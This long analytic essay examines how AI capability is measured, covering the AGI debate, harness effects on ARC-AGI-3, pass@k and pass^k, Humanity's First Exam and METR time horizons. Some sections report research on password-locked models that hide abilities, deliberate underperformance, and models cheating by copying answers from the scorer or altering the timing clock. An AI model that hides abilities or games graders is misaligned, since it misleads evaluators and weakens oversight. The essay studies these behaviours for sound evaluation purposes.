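*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case against this style of objection. It was written before the *Nature* exchange and is about whether language models have mental states at all. It argues that objections based on a model's origins or its odd failures are not decisive. People have odd failures too, and we don't conclude from them that people can't reason or remember. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often confidently remember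 seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list.

Such parallels don't show that models and people fail equally often or equally badly. Grzankowski and colleagues argue only that it can be reasonable to credit a model with undemanding mental states such as beliefs. Even if they are right, that is far from showing that a model is AGI.

### The premise that matters most

Most of the critics could accept that people have general intelligence and that models do very well on many tests. The two sides mainly disagree about whether general intelligence is the best explanation of the models' scores. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned whether even people have general intelligence, because it is unclear what a fully general intelligence would be, but little of the published dispute depends on this.

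When we judge people by their behaviour, we also draw on what we already know about them, so applying the same standard to a model means considering what we know about it too. Someone who passes a medical exam has lived in the world for decades, has read a tiny fraction of what a language model was trained on, and couldn't have memorised thousands of similar exams. Those facts rule out explanations for the person's score that remain possible for a model. Maudlin is right that taking them into account is ordinary good reasoning, not prejudice.

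Suppose, as an invented example, that a generally intelligent person or model has a 90% chance of passing a varied set of exams. A person without general intelligence might have a 1% chance, while a model without it might have a 30% chance because of its training. If we initially think general intelligence is as likely as not, a pass would raise our confidence in it to about 99% for the person and 75% for the model. The same result can therefore justify different conclusions, even when we judge both by the same rule.

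Chen and colleagues' case would be stronger if models passed tests with newly written problems, altered rules or key information removed. Such tests are harder to pass without the ability, so passing them should raise our confidence more. Maudlin's table is a weak objection when a model passes them, because he intended it as a point about the concept of intelligence and no real computer could store a table that large. The realistic alternative to general intelligence is a large collection of partly general skills that work well on familiar kinds of problem and badly elsewhere. Broad scores on familiar benchmarks do little to distinguish the two, and GPT-5's uneven profile fits a collection of skills rather well.

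The philosophical objection that behaviour can never be enough is harder to answer with tests, but it is less relevant to capability, because whether a model can do most of what people can do is a question about behaviour. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, a philosophical paper, considers the worry that AI systems may be especially good at gaming tests and lack the biology that people share with other animals. It treats the worry as strongest against claims that behaviour alone could prove consciousness.

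### Does economic output settle the matter?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that if models really matched people across most cognitive tasks, one might expect to see it in the economy. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. Chen and colleagues hold that profitability is a possible result of general intelligence, not part of what it is.

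Chen and colleagues are right about the definition, but an effect can be evidence of something without being part of its definition. The bigger weakness is in the evidence, because Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and the studies that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite on how many work tasks AI can do are from 2023 and can't show what 2026 models can do.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Anyone who judged AI's effect by coding activity would greatly overestimate the increase in finished software. This is another problem of construct validity, because coding activity is a flawed measure of output.

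The gap could arise even if the models wrote perfect code, because people still have to decide what a program should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks before releasing it. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and leaves the rest unchanged, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. Releases would then rise by 30%, as the study found. Downloads depend on how much software people want, and better programming doesn't increase that.

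The same calculation counts against the stronger claim that a system matches people across most cognitive tasks. Such a system should also be able to help with planning, reviewing and testing, so delays at those stages should shrink too. Either the AI tools in the study couldn't do enough of that work, or their users hadn't yet assigned it to them. The totals don't show which explanation is right, since a company may require human review of code that a model could have reviewed well.

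Benchmarks built to resemble paid work don't yet fill this gap. Zhu's sample included four, one of which was GDPval, a test of professional tasks, but they didn't form a separate factor from the academic tests. So they may add less evidence than their names suggest about whether a model can do a job. A better field test would randomly assign whole projects to teams with and without AI and let the AI attempt every stage. It would then count the finished products that meet a standard set in advance and the hours people spent on each.

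## How the test set-up changes what a model appears able to do

The same model may score very differently on a benchmark in different set-ups. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored either 62.7% or 98.6% on the same set of games, depending on what the harness let it remember. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the search for a set-up that brings out a model's best performance. With too little elicitation, a capable model can look weak, but evaluators can also help a model so much that its score mostly reflects their own work.

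### Ways to raise a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can fix a payroll program that underpays staff in leap years. The easiest part of the test to improve is the prompt. The evaluator can explain what the program should do, specify the form of the answer, or add worked examples. Details that seem irrelevant can also affect the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

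Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before answering. A model might change the first suspicious line of the payroll program at low effort, but trace how the program counts the days in February at high effort.

Tools let the model test its ideas. If the harness lets it run the payroll program, it can find out that its first fix doesn't work and try another. Memory lets it build on earlier steps. The harness might keep the full record of what the model has done, a summary, or only the notes the model wrote.

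The evaluator can also run the model several times and have a selector, such as a set of tests or a second model, pick one answer. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include a correct answer about 89% of the time. If the selector then finds the correct answer in 70% of those cases, the system succeeds about 62% of the time. Much of the improvement over 20% is due to the selector. If the selector compares answers with a hidden solution, a customer without that solution can't get the same result.

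The most expensive step is further training, such as fine-tuning the model on correct repairs to other programs.

A model may score low only because the evaluator stopped trying new set-ups too early. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might work. A low score shows how the model performed in the set-ups that evaluators tried, and it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability when they tried many.

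The test set-up can also make a model appear more capable than it is. If the evaluator mentions in the prompt that the bug is in the line that counts February's days, the model only has to fix the bug, not find it. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude such help by counting only "reasonable" prompts, meaning ones that don't effectively supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, it is reasonable to ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. It is harder to decide what is reasonable for a complicated harness, as the dispute over one benchmark shows.

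### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet. The games are based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is how efficiently one learns new skills.

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and replies with one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying actions and watching what changes. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and they used automated play to check that random actions would almost never win a level beyond the first.

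Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. It keeps a further 55 fully private games for a competition.

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play the games for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

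The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for the level is

level score = (h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that never completes the level gets nothing. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions. A model that beats the baseline earns a little extra credit, so finishing one level unusually quickly can make up for a slow one. ARC Prize limits this credit by capping h/a, the baseline number of actions divided by the model's, at 1.15.

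Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and fails level 5. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4)/15, or about 52%. A model that fails level 5 can't score more than 10/15, however few actions it takes on the other four. The final score is the average over all the games.

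Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can generate thousands of words of reasoning between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needed, not how much computation.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 0.50%. The prompt contained little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

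### Two settings that tripled a score

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that came before Astra, had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had finished much longer commercial games, such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found when they read the model's attempts at the benchmark.

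The model reasoned privately before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning as soon as the model had moved. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 grids. An efficient player may need a few hundred moves to finish a game, and by then the harness would have deleted most of what the model had seen.

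OpenAI's researchers reran the public games with two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. The researchers estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. That average is far below 100% because many people didn't finish.

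The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the set-up. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so neither probably revealed the solution to one. The experiment is good evidence that the official score understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. It is weaker evidence of the exact size of the effect, because OpenAI had an interest in the result and tested only the 25 public games. The two totals don't show how much each setting contributed.

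According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores use a standard method without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder also described a remaining dispute over whether ARC Prize had disadvantaged OpenAI's model by using an older type of interface.

### GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

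| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost, to the nearest $100 | Provider Adapter cost, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
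| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Press reports mostly compared 62.7% with 99.9%, but those two runs differ in reasoning effort as well as in the harness. The adapter raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and by about 80 points at low effort.

The 99.9% is also the highest of six adapter scores that are close together. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is smaller than one game's share of the 55-game score, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the difference gives no reason to think that Astra plays better at high effort than at maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.99%.

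With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. The gap is almost ten whole games, which seems like a lot to be luck, though only repeated runs could rule that out. Possibly, a model with private reasoning switched off has to reason in its visible replies, which the harness can carry forward. At low effort, it may reason privately and then lose that reasoning. This is a guess, but the replays that ARC Prize publishes might help to test it.

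With the model set to no reasoning effort, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and most of the improvement must have come from something else. The obvious candidate is better handling of long histories.

Forgetting also raised the cost. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost about $475 per game, compared with about $315 for the adapter run. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

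With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So on these games, it learned from less experience than the median person who completed the level. This result counts against ARC Prize's prediction that people would still use actions more efficiently than AI even after models could finish the games.

Some reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, which had published that comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra was also far ahead when both models' reasoning was preserved. The nearest available comparison there is 98.6% to 38.3%, although Astra's score is from the semi-private games and Sol's is from the public ones.

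### Who made the adapter, and who can use it

TNW described the Provider Adapter as OpenAI's, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "OpenAI's custom" harness. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had built special software for the test and produced the 99.9% result itself.

According to ARC Prize's published testing policy, however, ARC Prize runs the evaluations itself, using test software whose code is public. In the adapter condition, that software switches on memory features designed by the model's provider, in this case OpenAI. OpenAI recommends both features to outside developers, and TNW itself noted that any developer can use them. Outsiders can also run the test software with their own accounts, though only ARC Prize can supply the semi-private games.

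The adapter isn't specific to OpenAI in principle, since other companies' models also have memory features. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, so a reader needs to check which one was used before comparing two models. With three companies above 97%, the benchmark also no longer shows much difference between the leading models.

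### A shared harness or the provider's own settings

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes models comparable. If every company uses its own memory system, a difference between two scores may come from the models or the memory systems. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions. The harness provides everything needed to win, and deciding what to write down is part of the challenge. Astra did this rather well, and in one game it kept notes in a compact code of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

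OpenAI argues that a test that deletes GPT-5.6 Sol's past reasoning measures the model in a condition few customers will encounter. It trained the model to work with that reasoning available, and its products keep the reasoning. OpenAI adds that a benchmark rarely measures a model alone, since someone always has to choose the settings.

Giving two models the same harness, like giving them the same prompt, does not guarantee a fair comparison. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model trained to keep its plans there loses more than one trained to write everything in its replies.

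The comparison with people is an even clearer reason to use the adapter. The human players in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. If the question is whether Astra learns new games as efficiently as they did, deleting its reasoning after every move puts it at an unequal disadvantage. But the people had no notepad or computer, so a programming tool would give a model an advantage over them. ARC Prize also ran Astra with such a tool, in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

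The adapter score is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what Astra can do as OpenAI supplies it, and the Standard score to a researcher who wants to know which company's model performs best with the same bare interface. ARC Prize now plans to publish both with clear labels, which is better than publishing only one.

This is a change from *ARC-AGI-3*, which planned to report official scores without a harness. But the paper also predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Preserved reasoning and compaction have also been built into companies' systems, so a rule about what counts as part of "the model" will need revising every few years.

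### When a harness contains the solution

To show the most extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The harness would get the same score with any model, or without one, so the score provides no information about a model.

A prompt written for a particular game can give the model much of the information it would otherwise have to find. Suppose the player has to rotate a shape until it matches a symbol on a door. If the prompt explains this, the model no longer has to explore or work out the goal, which are two of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. It still has to plan its moves, so success would be evidence that it can plan, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

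Other harnesses contain general methods that happen to suit the test. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model write code to search its own history. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, the model scored 0% either way. ARC Prize took these results as clear evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

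The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. ARC Prize itself says the harness builders had worked with three games, and the game with the 97.1% score wasn't one of them. If so, the harness worked on at least one new game and failed on another. These results are a reason to test harnesses on many unseen games, but they also show that Opus 4.6 could play at least one game that seemed beyond it, judging by its official score.

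NVIDIA's harness, an agent system called AVO, is a harder case. The company originally developed it to speed up programs that run on its chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of what it has tried, and a supervisor component steers the model towards a new approach when it gets stuck. When NVIDIA connected AVO to the ARC-AGI-3 games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the model, the system completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100.

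In the subtitle of its announcement, NVIDIA says the project raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports 30.16% at high effort in ARC Prize's own set-up. ARC Prize's official scores are for the semi-private games, while NVIDIA used the public ones and a different effort setting. NVIDIA acknowledges later in the announcement that the difference between the two scores doesn't measure what AVO contributed. It is unclear whether the difference overstates or understates that contribution, because ARC Prize called the public games easier than the semi-private ones in its paper but harder in its later testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

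NVIDIA says that the model received no rules or goals, and AVO is unlikely to contain many hints about puzzle games because it was first built to write fast chip software. However, NVIDIA took some of the design of the game interface from *VISTA* (2026), a harness for this kind of visual game. VISTA had also completed all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. The 25 public games had been available for months, so anyone building a harness could test each design choice on them and keep whatever raised the score. This process can fit a harness to the games even if the designer never writes down a rule for any of them.

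The result therefore shows that Claude Opus 5 and AVO together can complete the public games. ARC Prize could test whether AVO is as general as NVIDIA believes by running it unchanged on the semi-private games. Running AVO with a much weaker model would show how well the harness performs without a strong one, and running Claude Opus 5 on the same public games with AVO's memory or supervisor switched off would show what each part adds.

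According to Noqta, a technology site, Chollet would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that are open to every customer, as long as the tester reports them. His rule would allow the Provider Adapter and exclude the replay harness. It doesn't settle whether AVO is allowed, because AVO is a general system with an interface adapted to the games, which makes it partly custom-made.

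### Recovering abilities that nobody can see

Nobody knows a model's true ability on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody can tell whether any harness has brought out all of it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models in which they had hidden known abilities.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the model appeared weak. They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further without the password, and compared the result with how well it performed when given the password.

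Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on the tasks that required long answers. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others as well, even when each subject had its own password.

This supports Harding and Sharadin's view that success after very little extra training is evidence that the model already had the ability. Here researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability was already there, but they have no such check for an ordinary model.

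Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers improved, but often stayed well below their full ability no matter how many examples the team used. This is a serious limitation when evaluators want to know whether a model can do something no human expert can, because nobody can write good examples for it to train on.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

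A password is an artificially simple lock, and most of the locks were added by fine-tuning, which is often easy to undo. To check whether this mattered, the team trained some very small models with the password from the beginning. These could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples. The main experiments used models of about seven billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, so they are better evidence that the method can work than that it will work on a model like Astra.

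In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist attempts to bring out a hidden ability, making it harder to recover than in earlier studies. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. They recommended fine-tuning as the most reliable method when evaluators have the access to do it. Outside evaluators often don't, because companies keep their models' parameters private.

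A model may also perform below its ability deliberately, and a low score alone doesn't distinguish that from inability.

Evaluation organisations have made some of this routine. In its 2024 guidelines for elicitation, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, asks evaluators to separate a model's real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals and broken tools, that better elicitation would probably fix. The deleted reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol's official test would be a good candidate for the spurious kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published a protocol for running elicitation as a controlled experiment, so that evaluators can tell whether a new prompt or tool improved performance.

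An evaluator who follows this approach would tune the prompts and tools on one set of problems, freeze them, and then report the score on problems not used in the tuning. The evaluator would also publish how long the tuning took. If two models each score 40%, one after an afternoon of tuning and the other after three months, the first probably has more room to improve.

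## Repeated trials: succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Even with the same prompt, tools and harness, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A benchmark score is usually the average success rate on a single attempt. It doesn't show whether retrying after a failure would help or whether the model would succeed again, so some evaluators run the model on each problem several times.

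They report the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model has the same chance p of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%. Both figures are correct, so a company can make the same model look nearly perfect or rather unreliable by choosing which one to publish.

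### Estimating the two rates

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that the model succeeded c times in n attempts. The standard method is to imagine picking k of those n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. C(n − c, k) of the selections contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

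pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

With k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts out of six. If the model succeeded on five of the six attempts, five of those 15 selections contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

| Successes in six attempts | Estimated pass@4 | Estimated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
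| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Substituting c/n for p in the earlier formulas is simpler but gives biased estimates. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and is tested twice. A quarter of the time it succeeds twice, and the simple method gives 100%. Half the time it succeeds once, and the method gives 25%. The estimates average 37.5%, which is too high. The counting formula gives 100% and 0% in those two cases, which averages to exactly 25% over all outcomes.

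Pass@k can overstate ability on tests where guessing works. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a pass@10 of 94%. The measure makes more sense for problems such as writing a program, where a random answer is almost never right and a user can often check whether the program works.

### Two models with the same average

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator estimates the rates for each problem separately and then averages them. Pooling all the attempts first would assume that every problem is equally hard for the model, and that assumption can be badly wrong. The table compares two imaginary models that both average 50%.

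| Model | Single attempt | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

One model might succeed half the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. The first is better for someone who can recognise a correct answer, because four tries will nearly always produce one, whereas retrying the second on a task it can't do wastes money. The second is better for someone who can't check the answers, as long as they know which tasks it can do.

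Telling these models apart takes at least two attempts at each task. Two are usually enough, because the consistent model's two results on a task always match, while the other model's match only half the time.

Real models are somewhere in between. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, an early model for writing programs, solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. So its chance on some problems was far below 28.8%, and extra attempts did little to help it solve those.

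### An exam of easy questions

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that uses pass^k to test whether models can answer simple questions every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and is also the example in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

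According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the other three questions in a family change the wording, objects or layout of the original question but keep its logic. This matters because repeating one prompt can make a model look more reliable than it is. If the software always picks the model's top-scoring token, the model may give the same right answer four times and still fail when the wording changes.

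DeepMind collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models. Its main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which means 16 correct answers. This measure is so strict that a model with 23 of 24 answers right in a family scores only 33%. Its estimated pass^4 is 33% for the question it missed once and 100% for the other three, and the family score is the product of the four estimates.

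The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on pass^4, with 92.4%. Faisal reports 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models. There is no sign in the ranking that DeepMind designed the exam to favor Google's models, despite its obvious interest in them.

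### What 92.4% means when errors cluster

If all 16 answers were equally likely to be right and errors were independent, Astra would need to be right about 99.5% of the time to score 92.4% (0.995^16 ≈ 0.92). But its actual success rate on a single attempt was 97.8%, according to Faisal. Under the same assumptions, that rate would produce 16 correct answers in only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70).

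Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few families. A hypothetical model might never make a mistake on 92% of families and answer each question in the other 8%, the difficult ones, correctly 72.5% of the time. Its average would be 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.725, or 97.8%. It would almost never get all 16 answers right in a difficult family, so its family pass^4 would be about 92%. Four attempts at a difficult question would include at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. All three figures are close to Astra's.

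So Astra is better described as almost perfectly dependable on most of these kinds of question and often wrong on a few. The 92.4% doesn't mean that it makes a mistake about once in every 200 answers, whatever the question. This unevenness helps users who can tell which kinds are difficult, but other users get no warning from a string of correct answers to easy questions.

In the error analysis, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down: 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% from miscounting objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%. If at least 73% of the errors fall on those questions, the error rate on them is at least about twice the rate on text-only questions.

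Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason. If it sees four mugs where there are five, careful arithmetic won't correct the count. The model may also misread the picture in the same way on the next attempt, which would help explain why the errors cluster.

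### What the exam leaves out

DeepMind wrote the original question for each family in May and June 2026 and tried it four times on each of five models. It kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that each model gets wrong 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing this filter. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for people and surprising for a leading model to fail. The questions are therefore not a random sample of what people ask chatbots.

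The exam therefore overstates how often the panel's models fail at simple questions in general. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so a question that only OpenAI's models found hard had fewer chances to be included. This may have helped Astra a little. Newer models may also have weaknesses that the panel's models lacked. Google invited the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong. This should help find such weaknesses but will again select for failures.

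People also do less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, while Astra's was 97.8%. People probably make more careless mistakes and fewer strange ones, and they would correct many of the careless ones if they looked again. To compare reliability, DeepMind would need to give people the same four questions several times, although they would remember their earlier answers.

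Kelly and colleagues asked the models single questions, without web search or the ability to run code, so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but a product that can enlarge part of a picture before counting the mugs might make fewer mistakes.

Another limit is that a language model marks the answers. If the marker wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200, at random, a perfect model would score only about 92% on family pass^4, which requires 16 successes in a row. The real error rate may be much lower, because short answers such as a number or a list of colours are easy to mark. Even so, a careful evaluator would have people check the rejected answers in otherwise perfect families.

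DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Anyone can inspect the other 112.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures reliability on longer tasks by estimating a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model worked for four hours.

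METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time that people need, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve reaches 80%, so METR doesn't run a separate, stricter test to find it.

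METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the set of tasks METR used at the time. Those two numbers imply a b of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
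| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A user who needs Opus 4.5 to succeed four times in five has to keep to tasks of less than half an hour, although someone who reads only the 50% figure may expect it to handle half a day's work. For a 99% success rate, the curve gives a task length of about seven seconds. That number is meaningless in practice, because the method assumes that success falls smoothly with task length, and a few badly scored short tasks could change the result completely.

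The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, much shorter than Opus 4.5's, but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. Their success-rate curves cross at about 45 minutes, which suggests that Codex-Max was more reliable on tasks shorter than that and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. The estimates were too uncertain to be confident of this, since METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20.

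A 50% horizon has the same ambiguity as the two imaginary models' averages. Opus 4.5 might succeed on half of its attempts at each five-hour task, or it might succeed every time on half of those tasks and never on the rest. The curve combines results from different tasks, so a user has to look at repeated attempts at each task to tell which is true.

### When a model cheats

A model can get credit for a task without doing it, for example by copying the expected answer from the scoring program or changing the clock that measures how fast its code runs. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating.

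The effect can be large. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at four-hour tasks, succeeding honestly on 50, cheating on 20 and failing on 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on four-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 50% | 4 hours |
| Attempt left out | 62.5% | about 10 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | about 17 hours |

The horizons are calculated on the assumption that the curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's and that cheating raises the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. On a curve that flat, a difference of 20 percentage points in the success rate at one task length becomes a fourfold difference in the horizon.

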